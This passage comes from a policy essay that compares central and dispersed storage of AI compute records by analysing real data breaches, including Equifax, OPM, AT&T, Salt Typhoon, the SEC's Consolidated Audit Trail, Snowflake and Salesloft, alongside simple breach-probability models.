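Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate US credit reporting. They hold files on mostly the same people, so having three companies does little to divide the country's credit records among holders. When the federal consumer finance bureau published a study of the industry, its then head, Richard Cordray, said each company had files on about 200 million Americans, drawn from roughly 10,000 sources (*Prepared Remarks by Richard Cordray on a Credit Reporting White Paper*). Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025) still describes the three as storing credit information on over 200 million consumers.

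The three credit bureaus hold copies of much the same records, so the Equifax breach is evidence about copying. It exposed 147 million people. If each bureau had covered a different third of the population, the same failure would have exposed about 49 million. Excellent security at Experian and TransUnion would not have kept the Social Security numbers exposed at Equifax secret.

If each bureau has an illustrative 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others, a person with files at all three has about a 6 percent chance of having at least one exposed that year. Over ten years, that chance rises to 45 percent, compared with 18 percent for a person with a file at only one bureau.

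For the data stolen from Equifax, the three bureaus' files were probably nearly identical. The thieves took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers, which don't depend on which bureau a lender reports to. GAO notes that the information each bureau holds on a person can vary, but the differences are mostly in credit history. Lenders report to the bureaus voluntarily, so a loan may appear in one file and not in another.

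The records are also split among the 10,000 or so sources that report to the bureaus (banks, card companies and others), each of which has records of its own customers. A loan reported to all three bureaus is therefore on file in at least four places. This is like the earlier example of a split register plus an agency copy, but with three copies of the whole.

Nobody chose to keep three copies of credit records to protect the data, and compute records could also end up duplicated by accident. If a chipmaker, a distributor and a cloud company must each verify the same customer and keep the identity papers, the customer's KYC file exists in three places, even if everyone calls the system decentralised.

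Keeping copies at more than one credit bureau did have one benefit, because it gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, an alternative to Equifax. The IRS used Equifax to verify the identity of people requesting their tax records. When the breach became public, it had already chosen Experian as the replacement, but Equifax had formally challenged the decision. Three weeks after the announcement, the IRS gave Equifax a short-term contract worth $7.25 million because it considered the service too critical to lapse. It suspended that contract after its own security review, and Experian took over once GAO had rejected Equifax's challenge. With only one bureau in the country, the IRS would have had no replacement, but extra copies also raise the risk that people's records will be exposed.

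The breach also weakened identity checks. Credit bureaus use the data they collect to write questions that, in theory, only the right person can answer. After the breach, the US Postal Service dropped some of those questions and began mailing people a code to confirm their address. Officials at several agencies worried that criminals could use the stolen details even against agencies that had never dealt with Equifax.

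Equifax also did not warn those agencies, its main federal customers, before telling the public, because its contracts required notice only when a breach directly involved the systems that served the government. The IRS and the Social Security Administration then rewrote their contracts, and the IRS cut the deadline for notice on its credit-reporting contract from 24 hours to one hour. A government that leaves compute records with companies would need the same kind of clause from the start, covering all of a holder's systems, or it may not learn of a theft until the public does.

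Keeping records in private hands doesn't avoid creating a single valuable target for attackers when the private holders are very large. Compute records left with the companies that own the chips would have the same problem, since five of those companies own most of the computing power.

### A contractor's login at the personnel office

OPM's background-investigation files held more sensitive information about each person than Equifax's did. Applicants for a clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health, and investigators then interview people who know them. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the National Security Agency, called the stolen data "a gold mine for a foreign intelligence service", according to Inverse.

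OPM said the theft affected 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for a background investigation, and most of the others were applicants' spouses or partners. The attackers also took personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Because many people were in both groups, the combined total is usually given as 22.1 million. OPM at first said on its website that about 1.1 million of the records included fingerprints, as quoted in Strategic Finance's *The Biggest Government Hack Yet*. The agency later raised that figure to 5.6 million.

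A near-complete register can also expose people who are missing from it. A foreign intelligence service that has the clearance files of most US diplomats can compare them with an embassy's staff list and look more closely at anyone whose file is missing. Half the files would be much less useful for this, because too many people would be missing for innocent reasons. Splitting records helps most in cases like this, where the full set is worth more than its parts combined.

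OPM hired companies, mainly USIS and KeyPoint Government Solutions, to do some of its background investigations, and intruders broke into both. The USIS breach, which became public in August 2014, exposed files on at least 25,000 people. OPM ended its contracts with USIS, and KeyPoint took on more of the work. In December, OPM began warning roughly 48,000 federal employees that a breach at KeyPoint might have exposed their details.

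Contractors holding parts of the data had at least two breaches, as one would expect of smaller holders. But OPM lost the records of roughly 300 times as many people as the two contractors combined. If the contractors' parts had been the only records, an attacker would have needed a great many such breaches to match the OPM loss.

The attackers entered OPM's network in May 2014 with a KeyPoint employee's login. It is not clear that they got it through KeyPoint's own breach. OPM was already watching another intruder, which it expelled later that month without noticing the second. It didn't discover the second intrusion until April 2015, so the attackers had about eleven months in the network, compared with 76 days at Equifax. OPM still let most users log in with only a password. A second factor, such as a smart card, would have made a stolen password much less useful.

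An attacker who entered the network through the contractor's account could work towards all the records, including millions that KeyPoint had never handled. The security of a central store therefore also depends on the least secure person or organisation that can log in to it.

The way outsiders connect to a central register can greatly change its breach risk. Suppose an agency's own defences leave a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year, and 20 outside contractors each have a 1 percent chance of losing a login that leads to the full register. If these risks are independent, the total chance of a breach is about 19 percent. If a second login factor stops nine out of ten of the stolen logins, the total falls to about 3 percent, even though the register is still central.

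McKernon and colleagues recommend that governments run their proposed model registries directly, with minimal outsourcing to third parties. The OPM breach supports this recommendation, but following it would remove only some of the outside routes into a registry, because the companies it covers must still send it information. A distributor that reports chip sales doesn't need to read anyone else's entries, so its account could be limited to adding new ones. KeyPoint's investigators needed broader access to do their jobs. Limited accounts wouldn't be enough on an unsegmented network, where an intruder who gets in anywhere can search for passwords that give wider access, as the attackers did at Equifax.

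The contractors' role does not excuse OPM. The House Oversight Committee spent a year investigating how a foreign adversary had obtained the data. In its report, *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the committee blamed failures ranging from senior leadership to outdated technology, according to a summary by Krebs on Security (2016). As at Equifax, ordinary neglect let the attackers in, and keeping so many records in one place determined how much they could take.

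When Attorney General William Barr announced the Equifax charges in 2020, he also blamed China for the OPM theft. If he was right about both, one government took records from two unrelated holders, one private and one public, and could join them by Social Security number. It is then realistic to assume that this kind of attacker will hold all the records stolen from separate holders.

Equifax and OPM both offered victims the usual compensation, credit monitoring, which can alert people to fraud such as someone borrowing in their name. But it doesn't protect them from a foreign intelligence service that knows who has both money problems and a security clearance. There is also no obvious equivalent to credit monitoring for a company when a rival government has records of its data centers and computing budget.

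### The argument from better defences

Defenders of central stores can reasonably reply that both organisations were badly run, and that the idea shouldn't be judged by its worst examples. A well-run central store can pay for round-the-clock monitoring, specialist staff and regular test attacks, which a small reseller can't afford.

Equifax and OPM are famous because they were breached. Databases that keep intruders out don't draw the scrutiny that leads to a 241-page congressional report. These two cases therefore can't show how often central stores are breached, or whether small holders do better.

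The two breaches suggest that money was not the main obstacle. Equifax had revenue of about $3 billion in 2016. It had already bought the device that would have revealed the theft, but failed to renew the certificate the device needed to work. The patch for Struts was free. OPM, with its old systems, could more plausibly claim to be short of money, but requiring a second login factor was a common defence. A large budget helps most with expensive protections, and these attackers got in where cheap ones were missing.

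Incentives may explain more than budgets do. The people in Equifax's files were mostly not its customers and couldn't take their records elsewhere. Regulators did not make up for that lack of customer pressure. GAO explains that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce data-security rules against credit bureaus but had no power under its main statute to examine them routinely, so it typically had to wait for an incident. The consumer finance bureau could examine the larger credit bureaus but had no authority over the main federal rule on safeguarding their data. Three large companies are in principle much easier to inspect than thousands of small ones, but concentration offers this advantage only if some agency has both the duty and the power to inspect them.

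Size clearly helped Equifax after the breach. It still had intact logs of the attackers' commands, and it reran their queries on a fast separate system to identify whose data they had taken. A small distributor might keep no such logs and never learn that it had lost data. Comparisons of known breaches therefore probably make small holders look safer than they are.

After the OPM breach, the US government kept a central store but changed who ran it. The Defense Department took responsibility for building and securing a new computer system for background investigations, and in 2019 it took over most of the investigations. The government evidently thought better defences were more practical than dispersal for records that officials need to search every day.

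A smaller incident in January 2024 best supports that view. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which companies used to report dangerous chemicals and how they protected them. The tool resembles a register of AI data centers more closely than credit files do, because it listed sensitive sites and their weaknesses. Intruders got into an Ivanti remote-access device connected to the system, installed a program that let them send the device commands, and used the program several times over two days.

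CISA warned that the intruders might have gained access to companies' chemical surveys, vulnerability assessments and site security plans, details of people submitted for terrorism screening, and user accounts. All the information was encrypted, and CISA said the intruders' type of access did not expose the keys. It found no evidence that they had copied data out or moved beyond the Ivanti device. This does not prove that they took nothing, and CISA notified the companies and individuals anyway.

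Encryption helps only when the intruder can't use the system as a legitimate user would. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2015 that encryption would not have protected OPM's data, because the attackers had valid logins and the system would have decrypted the files for them. At CISA, the break-in was at the edge of the network and the encryption keys were elsewhere, so encryption apparently did protect the data.

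CISA's skill did not keep the intruders out of the device, though. Days earlier, it had issued an emergency directive telling other federal agencies to deal with flaws in Ivanti's products. If the government's cybersecurity agency can't always act on its own warning in time, it would be optimistic to expect that of an agency whose main job is export licensing. It is sensible to assume that someone will eventually get into part of a central compute register, so separate keys and segmentation matter more than strong perimeter defenses.

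CISA could also have held less data. Its legal authority for the chemical security programme had lapsed in July 2023, about six months before the intrusion, but the system still contained years of submissions. Congress might have revived the programme, which was a reason to keep the files, but in the meantime they served little regulatory purpose and could still be stolen.

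## Phone and stock-trading records: moving data from a central store to private firms

The Equifax and OPM breaches show what can happen to a large store of records, but not whether a country would be safer without one. Two changes in US policy come close to testing this. In 2015, Congress stopped the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main electronic eavesdropping agency, from collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and left the records with the phone companies. In 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, stopped requiring brokers to send most customers' names and addresses to a central database of trades.

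In both cases, the companies already had the records and would have kept them anyway. The government removed a central copy without adding any new holders. This is the easiest kind of dispersal to defend, because it leaves one fewer place from which the records can be stolen. Neither case is much of a guide to a rule that made hundreds of chip resellers start keeping customer files, because that rule would create new holders.

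### The NSA's copy of the phone records

The NSA's phone records listed which number had called which, and when, but not what anyone said. The agency had been collecting them for years, mostly about people it had no reason to suspect, when Edward Snowden, one of its contractors, revealed the programme in June 2013. President Obama then appointed a review group, which in December advised Congress to end government storage and have the records "held privately for the government to query when necessary", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The journalist Jeffrey Rosen, who interviewed group member Cass Sunstein the day after the group's report came out, said the government would need a court order to access the data under the plan.

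The group would have accepted either the phone companies or a private third party holding the records. These options are nearly opposite for breach risk, because the data stays divided if each phone company keeps its own records, while a third party that gathers everyone's records is another central store.

In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress chose to leave phone records with the phone companies. The NSA could no longer collect the records in bulk, but with a court's approval it could request those connected with a particular number. Carriers already kept such records to bill customers and run their networks, and the Act didn't require them to keep more. The NSA still received a copy of whatever matched its requests, so a much smaller central copy remained.

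The 2013 debate was mostly about what the government might do with everyone's phone records. Later events at the carriers are better evidence of how well private companies protect such records from others.

### Nearly every AT&T customer

In April 2024, thieves copied the call and text records of nearly all AT&T wireless customers. Krebs on Security's *Crooks Steal Phone, SMS Records for Nearly All AT&T Customers* (2024) puts the number at roughly 110 million people, about five times as many as the OPM breaches affected. A company that holds only part of a country's phone records can still lose data on far more people than a central government store of a different kind of data.

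In a report to investors, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), AT&T said that thieves got into its workspace on another firm's cloud platform and took files between 14 and 25 April. The records covered roughly May to October 2022, plus a single day in January 2023. The platform belonged to Snowflake, and several Snowflake customers lost data in the same campaign that spring. According to Krebs on Security, AT&T required no second login factor, so anyone with the right username and password could open the database. OPM had also failed to require a second factor a decade earlier.

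The files contained no names, Social Security numbers or message contents, but senators told AT&T in a letter that it is easy to find a name from a phone number (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2024). They wrote that the records would give criminals, spies and stalkers a logbook of customers' communications. Some of the records also contained information that could show where a person was when they made a call.

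AT&T (2024) acknowledged that the victims included customers of smaller phone brands that rent its network, whose records AT&T also held. Compute records could be exposed in the same way if a small cloud company rents its servers from a larger one, which then has its own record of how much they are used. Counting the brands that sell a service can therefore overstate how widely its records are spread.

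Splitting phone records among carriers also duplicates many of them, because every call has two ends. Suppose three carriers each have a third of the customers and people call one another at random. Each carrier has a record of every call that involves at least one of its customers, which is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 percent, of all calls. A thief who breaks into one carrier therefore gets records of more than half the country's calls. Chip sales and cloud rentals also have two sides. If the buyer and the seller both keep the invoice, splitting records by company still leaves a copy of each transaction in two places.

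AT&T learned of the theft in April but did not tell the public until 12 July. The US Justice Department had decided in May, and again in June, that a delay was warranted, according to Michigan Public's *AT&T says hackers stole 2022 call and text data* (2024). There may have been good reasons for the delay, but customers did not know for about three months that somebody had their call history.

### Salt Typhoon

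Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, is a better example of the attackers that compute records would face. By the end of December 2024, US officials had counted nine telecommunications companies among its victims. Fortune (2024) reports that the hackers obtained customers' call records and got access to the private communications of what officials called "a limited number of individuals".

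The count then grew well beyond phone companies. In August 2025, Brett Leatherman, the FBI's top cyber official, said that the group had hacked at least 200 American companies, as well as companies in 80 countries (Whittaker, 2025, *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon hacked at least 200 US companies*). Reports of the campaign also give a figure of 600, which is the number of organizations the FBI warned of the hackers' interest in their systems, not the number of confirmed breaches (DiMolfetta, *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says*). In February 2026, an FBI official told a conference that the group remained a broad threat to government and business (CyberScoop, 2026).

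The nine telecoms show why it is a mistake to treat breaches as independent, since one group breached them all. In a country with 30 carriers, each with a 10 percent chance of a breach over the life of such a campaign, the chance of nine or more breaches would be about 0.2 percent if they were independent. TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) reports that the group had been active since at least 2019 and worked through routers and surveillance systems.

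The model used q, the chance that one attack exposes every holder, to represent a common flaw or supplier. A patient government can have much the same effect without a shared flaw or supplier. It can use what it learns about carrier networks at one company to attack the next, and it may keep going after attackers seeking profit would stop. The nine companies probably had some equipment in common, but a group with several years could breach all nine even if their networks were completely different.

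Salt Typhoon also reached the systems that carriers maintain for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the hackers copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. Such information could be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than ordinary call records, because it may show which of the service's own people US authorities have noticed.

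This matters for any plan that leaves compute records with cloud providers and lets an agency request them. The agency needs a channel for its requests, and if every provider installs the same one, a flaw in it could expose records at all of them. The requests themselves are also sensitive. A smuggler who could read export officers' past requests to a provider would know which shell companies to abandon.

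### What a surviving central copy would have added

If the NSA had kept collecting phone records in bulk, AT&T would have been no safer, since it would still have held its own copy. The NSA's copy would have been one more place to steal the records from, like the agency copy in the earlier ten-company example.

The NSA's copy would also have been much more valuable to a thief than the AT&T files, which covered six months and a day on one network. The agency collected bulk records from more than one carrier and could keep them for five years.

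A central NSA copy would have given Salt Typhoon less additional information, because a group already inside nine carriers can get much of the same data from them. It may have to do more work to combine the records, and may find that the older ones are gone. If such a campaign has a 3 percent chance in a year of reaching every carrier, the chance of losing everything is 3 percent even without a central store. Adding an NSA copy with a 2 percent chance of a breach raises that to about 5 percent. If the carriers' risks were independent, the NSA copy would raise the chance from almost nothing to 2 percent. Dispersal avoids about 2 percentage points of risk in both cases, but that is about 40 percent of the total risk in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

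The NSA's copy of the phone records existed alongside the carriers' own, so it could only raise the risk of a breach, however well it was protected. The NSA very likely defends its networks much better than a phone company does, which would be a strong argument for central storage if its copy had replaced the carriers' records. But its defences were not perfect, since the debate began after a contractor took a large number of its secret documents.

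Removing the central copy of the phone records was probably the right decision on security grounds alone, but it did nothing to improve security at the carriers, where the thefts happened.

### The German court's two arguments

Germany tried something closer to what many compute proposals would require. A 2007 law implementing a European Union directive ordered phone and internet companies to keep records of everybody's calls, texts, emails and internet connections for six months, including the location of mobile calls. The German law made companies keep these records for the state's use, whereas the American Act left companies with records they already kept for their own reasons.

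The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 2 March 2010* (2010) struck down the law and ordered companies to delete the data they had gathered under it for the authorities. But the court did not rule out such storage, partly because the law left the records "held separately by many individual companies", so the state never had the whole collection and would need specific grounds for each request. The court thought this also made the state's use of the data easier to oversee.

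On security, however, the judges counted private storage against the law. They observed that the companies worked under cost pressure "with little incentive to ensure data security".

These two arguments are compatible. Dispersal can keep a government from seeing everything at once, even if every company's security is terrible, because the government requests records through legal channels and a judge can refuse. That check doesn't stop thieves. People who distrust the state may be right to want compute records kept by companies, but keeping them there doesn't make them safe from a foreign intelligence service.

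According to the fuller English translation of the German Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, the companies act in their own interest and have no official duties, while the data is valuable to many kinds of outsiders. This incentive problem is close to Varian's weakest-link result.

The court required the legislature to set a particularly high security standard that companies could not trade off freely against business costs. It concluded that four safeguards suggested by experts were in principle necessary: separate storage, strong encryption, approval by two people for any access, and tamper-proof logs of every access. It left the details to lawmakers, though the experts had proposed keeping the data on physically separate computers with no internet connection and storing the encryption keys elsewhere. The experts also proposed making companies pay for breaches whether or not they were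 at fault. The court also wanted an independent data protection officer involved in checking compliance, and penalties that reflected the seriousness of security failures.

AT&T's database would have failed this standard, since one person with one password could open it. The German deletion rule would have helped too. Companies had to delete the data within a month of the end of the six-month period, so nothing should have been more than about seven months old. The AT&T records were between 15 months and two years old when the thieves took them. But the German limit applied only to data that companies kept for the state, and separate rules let them keep records for their own purposes. To leave thieves with less to take, a deletion rule for compute records would need to cover a company's own copies as well.

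The court also held that the government was responsible for the storage even though private companies did it, because the government had ordered it and the companies were acting as its agents. The ruling concerns German constitutional law, but the reasoning is sensible in any country and could apply quite directly to compute records. If a government orders cloud providers to collect passport numbers and home addresses, it is partly responsible for a breach at one of them.

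A high standard for every holder would be hard for small firms to meet, a problem the court did not have to consider with large phone companies. A chip reseller with four employees can't easily maintain separate offline computers and two-person approval. It would probably pay a specialist to store its customer files. If many small resellers choose the same specialist, their records are back in a central store, which the government may not know exists.

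### One trail for every stock order

Stock-trading regulators went from scattered records to a central store, and later began removing information from it. Their reasons for wanting the store are the strongest argument for centralizing data in the two examples.

For several decades, regulators who wanted to know about trades sent brokers questionnaires called "blue sheets," after the color of the paper. In the late 1980s, the SEC and the exchanges replaced the paper with an electronic request system that is still in use, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Regulators later added audit trails that tracked orders in particular parts of the market, such as Nasdaq shares and options.

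In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of stock market value was temporarily wiped out, and some shares traded at more than $100,000 while others fell to $1, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation. The SEC took months to reconstruct what had happened. It concluded that it could not fully analyse the day's events from the existing audit trails, according to CAT LLC (2026), which runs the trading database that followed.

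The main difficulty was joining the records. A broker might combine several customers' orders, divide the result among exchanges and then reroute whatever did not trade. Each audit trail covered only part of this activity, in its own format. Investigators needed a piece of information that appeared in both records to connect them, and often there wasn't one. The SEC says that assembling a complete record was slow and prone to error.

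In 2012, the SEC therefore told the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which brokers regulate themselves, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It tracks each order for US-listed shares and options across brokers and exchanges, from start to finish. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 included an estimate of more than 58 billion new records a day, and actual volumes have been much higher. The exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024. FINRA (2026) still argues that a consolidated trail is essential for overseeing the market.

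Regulators of AI computing could run into the same difficulty. An AI company could split a training run among several cloud providers, as Egan and Heim feared, much as an investor's order can go to several exchanges. No provider would see the total. If the providers' records share no customer number or chip serial number, regulators may not be able to work out what happened by asking each provider for its files.

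Speed is a weaker reason to centralise compute records than stock-trading records. Stock orders can cross several markets in less than a second, whereas large training runs last for weeks and a shipment of servers takes days to cross an ocean, so an export officer can usually wait for record holders to reply. It would make sense to agree on common serial numbers and formats first, which adds little security risk, and then see how often anyone needs all the records in one place.

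### Taking the names out

The original plan for the CAT included each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number. A successful thief could have seen who many of the country's investors were and what they had bought. The designers kept personal details in a separate database from the trades, but both databases belonged to the same system.

In March 2020, the SEC let brokers stop sending Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT instead uses a code to recognise the same investor at different brokers. The broker converts the customer's Social Security number into another value and sends only that value. A separate part of the CAT converts that value into the code, which the broker never learns. The same Social Security number always produces the same code, so a regulator can follow one person's trades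 at every broker without knowing who the person is.

This left the central store with names, addresses and birth years, about as much personal information as phone books used to list, along with records of customers' trades. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, argued in 2020 that a criminal who knew a customer's name, address and recent trades could impersonate the customer or the broker and get into the account. Several senators also objected to the CAT's collection of personal data.

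In February 2025, the SEC agreed to remove most of this as well. Its *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) ended the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for people with Social Security or individual taxpayer numbers. The SEC's main reasons were that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get the same details from brokers, who must keep them anyway. To find out who is behind a code, a regulator can look up an account connected with it and ask the broker that opened the account.

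Suppose the CAT has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, and an investor uses two brokers that each have a 6 percent chance. Before the exemption, a thief who fully breached the CAT got the investor's name and complete trading history, so the risk of losing both was 2 percent. Now the thief also needs to get the name from one of the brokers. If the breaches are independent, the chance that the CAT and at least one broker are both breached is about 0.2 percent. The chance that at least one broker loses the investor's file is still nearly 12 percent, because the exemption did not change the brokers' security.

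The SEC accepts that regulators will work less efficiently. To identify the customer behind a suspicious trade, they should need to ask only one broker, even when the customer has accounts at several. But to find a particular person's trades, they may have to ask every broker in the country whether that person is a customer. The SEC hopes that brokers and exchanges will automate these requests, and it thinks technology has made this easier, but it issued the exemption before such a system existed.

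Asking every holder about one customer also tells each of them that the government is interested in that customer, a security risk the SEC's order doesn't mention. If an export officer asked 200 cloud providers for compute records on one suspected front company, 200 sales departments would learn of the inquiry, and so would any intruder reading their email. The officer could hide the name with the private set intersection that Egan and Heim suggest, or send decoy names along with the real one.

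The SEC gave up collecting names in the CAT as a precaution against theft, not in response to a known one, so the exemption can't show that the new arrangement prevents breaches. Removing the names reduced the harm a theft could do, but it did less to protect the trades themselves, which could still be very valuable to someone who wanted to copy a large fund's strategy. In June 2025, the SEC also withdrew a 2020 proposal to strengthen the CAT's data security, as Mondaq's *SEC Formally Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* reports.

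### Central trades, scattered names

The 2025 exemption did not cover companies or most foreign investors, and the CAT still had the names that brokers had already sent. In January 2026, the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) ended the reporting of names, addresses and birth years for all customers and required CAT LLC to have the stored ones deleted. Without the deletion, a thief could have continued to match old names with new trades for as long as people kept the same codes.

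Some in the industry wanted to go further and close the customer database, since its main remaining use was to connect codes with accounts. The codes stayed in use after the New York Stock Exchange's general counsel replied that the exchanges needed them to do their job as regulators. Without the codes, she wrote, the exchanges would have to send brokers more requests for customer information, at greater cost to both sides.

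In April 2026, the SEC asked for comments on the whole Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Cost was a big part of the complaint, since the annual budget had grown from an estimated $55.8 million in 2016 to over $248 million approved for 2025. Better Markets urged the SEC not to dismantle the CAT any further. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, also accepted in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the database would continue, but wanted the SEC to fund and run it. SIFMA had earlier proposed leaving identities with brokers until a regulator asked for them, so its members did not oppose all central storage.

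The SEC largely agreed. On 20 November 2026, it proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay its own costs with money from Congress, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Brokers and exchanges would report substantially the same trading data, still without personal details. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. In August, Accounting Today reported that such changes were unlikely before late 2027.

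The proposal would put the data under one agency, but its effect on breach risk is hard to predict. The CAT already stores the trades together. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* counts 29 owners, an arrangement the SEC considers difficult to administer. Many of the owners' regulatory staff can search the data, and they would still need to after the change. The OPM breach suggests that the number of people who can log in, and how they do it, would matter more than who formally owns the system. The SEC may also appoint another organisation to operate the system, which would then need the same scrutiny as OPM's contractors.

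After 16 years of argument, US regulators have settled on splitting the data by content. They keep the trades together so they can follow an order across the market. Brokers keep the names, since regulators can usually wait for those. A compute register could work the same way. Cloud providers would report chip-hours under a customer code, and an agency would add up the chip-hours for each code across providers. It would ask for a customer's name only when the total passed a threshold.

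This would be a clear improvement on a central file of passports and home addresses, but the code would hide much less than it does in the stock market, where an ordinary investor is one among many millions. It would protect small customers well but frontier AI companies hardly at all, because very few companies can afford the largest training runs. Anyone who saw that a single code had used 100,000 advanced chips for three months could probably guess the company's name from the news.

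Making the codes would also be harder. Social Security numbers have nine digits, so there are at most a billion. A thief who knew how the CAT converts them could try them all, so the method depends on keeping part of the process secret. Company registration numbers are usually public and far fewer, so guessing would be even easier if that secret leaked.

An American investor normally has one Social Security number for life, but a company that wants to avoid a threshold can register a new subsidiary, with a new number, in a few days. Three subsidiaries at three cloud providers would look like three customers. To connect them, somebody would have to compare the ownership information in their KYC files, which this arrangement leaves scattered among the providers. An agency could ask each provider to report a second code for the customer's ultimate owner, but that would work only if even the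 least careful provider had checked who the owner really was.

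## Snowflake, Salesloft and AI-run intrusions: one campaign against many holders

Leaving identity files with brokers or cloud providers limits a theft only if the thief has to break into each company separately. Two campaigns took data from hundreds of companies, with little extra work for each new victim. The victims of the 2024 Snowflake campaign had all made the same mistake, and those of the 2025 Salesloft campaign had all given the same supplier access to their records. If AI makes intrusions easy enough, thieves may not need their victims to have anything in common.

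### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake runs a cloud platform where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. Each customer has its own workspace and decides who can log in. In 2024, thieves got into many of these workspaces, including the one that held AT&T's call records.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the thefts with Snowflake and found no evidence that the thieves had got in by breaching Snowflake's own systems. In its report, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, Mandiant wrote that every case it handled "was traced back to compromised customer credentials". Malware had copied the usernames and passwords from infected computers, in some cases as early as 2020, and the thieves logged in with them.

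Any one of several simple precautions could have stopped the intrusions. TechTarget reports that the affected workspaces didn't require a second login factor or limit logins to trusted locations, and that many of the passwords hadn't changed for up to four years. Mandiant wrote that the campaign was "not the result of any particularly novel or sophisticated tool, technique, or procedure".

Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. One contractor often works for several organisations, sometimes with administrator access. Mandiant warned, in a passage The Stack quotes, that a single infected laptop can therefore let a thief into all of them. Small chip resellers could easily have this problem, because they tend to hire part-time IT contractors. If ten resellers used the same contractor, one infected laptop could expose all ten,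 even if their systems were separate.

The usual figure for the campaign is 165 organisations, but its meaning has changed. In June 2024, it was roughly the number that Mandiant and Snowflake had warned of possible exposure. Prosecutors now use it for customers whose data the thieves actually reached, as The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) points out, although their announcement also says "over 150". Either count is a small share of Snowflake's customers. The company had more than 9,820 at the time, according to CyberMaterial, so 165 is about 1.7 percent.

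A small group did all this. Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a former US soldier has been sentenced to 70 months for his role, according to Markovic (2026), in *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*. The US Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* says that Moucka and his co-conspirators stole billions of records and that the victims' customers included at least 100 million people. The group also advertised the data for sale on several criminal forums. A foreign intelligence service could therefore have bought one company's records without hacking anyone itself.

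### A repeated mistake and a flaw in the platform

The Snowflake thieves could get into a customer's workspace only if they had a working password and the customer required nothing more to log in. A flaw in Snowflake's software that opened every workspace would have exposed careful and careless customers equally. The model's shared weakness, with its yearly probability q, represents that kind of flaw. The Snowflake campaign falls somewhere between such a flaw and a series of unrelated accidents.

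Suppose 50 companies each hold an equal part of a register, and the average company has a 2 percent chance of losing its part in a year. That average could come about in three ways:

- Each company has its own 2 percent risk, independent of the others.
- Five companies don't require a second login factor, and there is a 20 percent chance that a campaign robs all five.
- All 50 use one platform, and there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw in it exposes everyone.

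The last column of the table is for the case where one buyer ends up with everything stolen in the year and harm grows faster than the number of records (a = 1.5, as before).

| Cause | Chance of any breach | Chance that five or more companies lose records | Chance that all 50 do | Expected harm, as a share of the harm from total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | 64% | 0.3% | almost zero | 0.4% |
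| Mistake shared by five | 20% | 20% | zero | 0.6% |
| Flaw in a shared platform | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The expected share of records lost is 2 percent in every row. The shared platform has by far the highest expected harm, although a regulator who counted only incidents would prefer it because it has no breach in 98 years out of 100. Compared with independent accidents, the shared mistake makes a loss at five or more companies about 60 times as likely but raises expected harm by only about half.

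A mistake that many companies share is also easier to correct than a flaw in the platform, which no customer can repair alone. An inspector can check which companies lack a second login factor, and any company that adds one is no longer exposed to this kind of campaign.

Still, Snowflake's default settings are part of the explanation for the thefts, because the company let customers protect large databases with only a password and many of them made that mistake. It began enforcing a second factor by default for human users of accounts created from October 2024. But according to The Hacker News, its documentation in August 2026 scheduled the final phase of ending password-only logins for August to October, more than two years after the thefts. Trial accounts and some limited reader accounts are exempt.

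One change to a common platform can protect thousands of companies, including those that would never have made it themselves. A regulator dealing with 50 resellers on 50 different systems would have to persuade each one separately. It may be worth requiring any platform that stores compute records to refuse password-only logins from the start.

### Salesloft's tokens

A second login factor would not have stopped the thefts of August 2025, because the thieves used stolen access tokens. Many companies had connected Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Each company had given Drift an access token, a digital key that one program presents to another without anyone typing a password. A thief with a copy of the token could read whatever the chatbot could.

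The intruders had prepared for months. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, they had access to a Salesloft account on GitHub, where the company kept software code, from March to June 2025, and later stole customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in Google's advisory on the thefts, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the intruders exported large amounts of data from Salesforce customers from at least 8 to 18 August. The researchers found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

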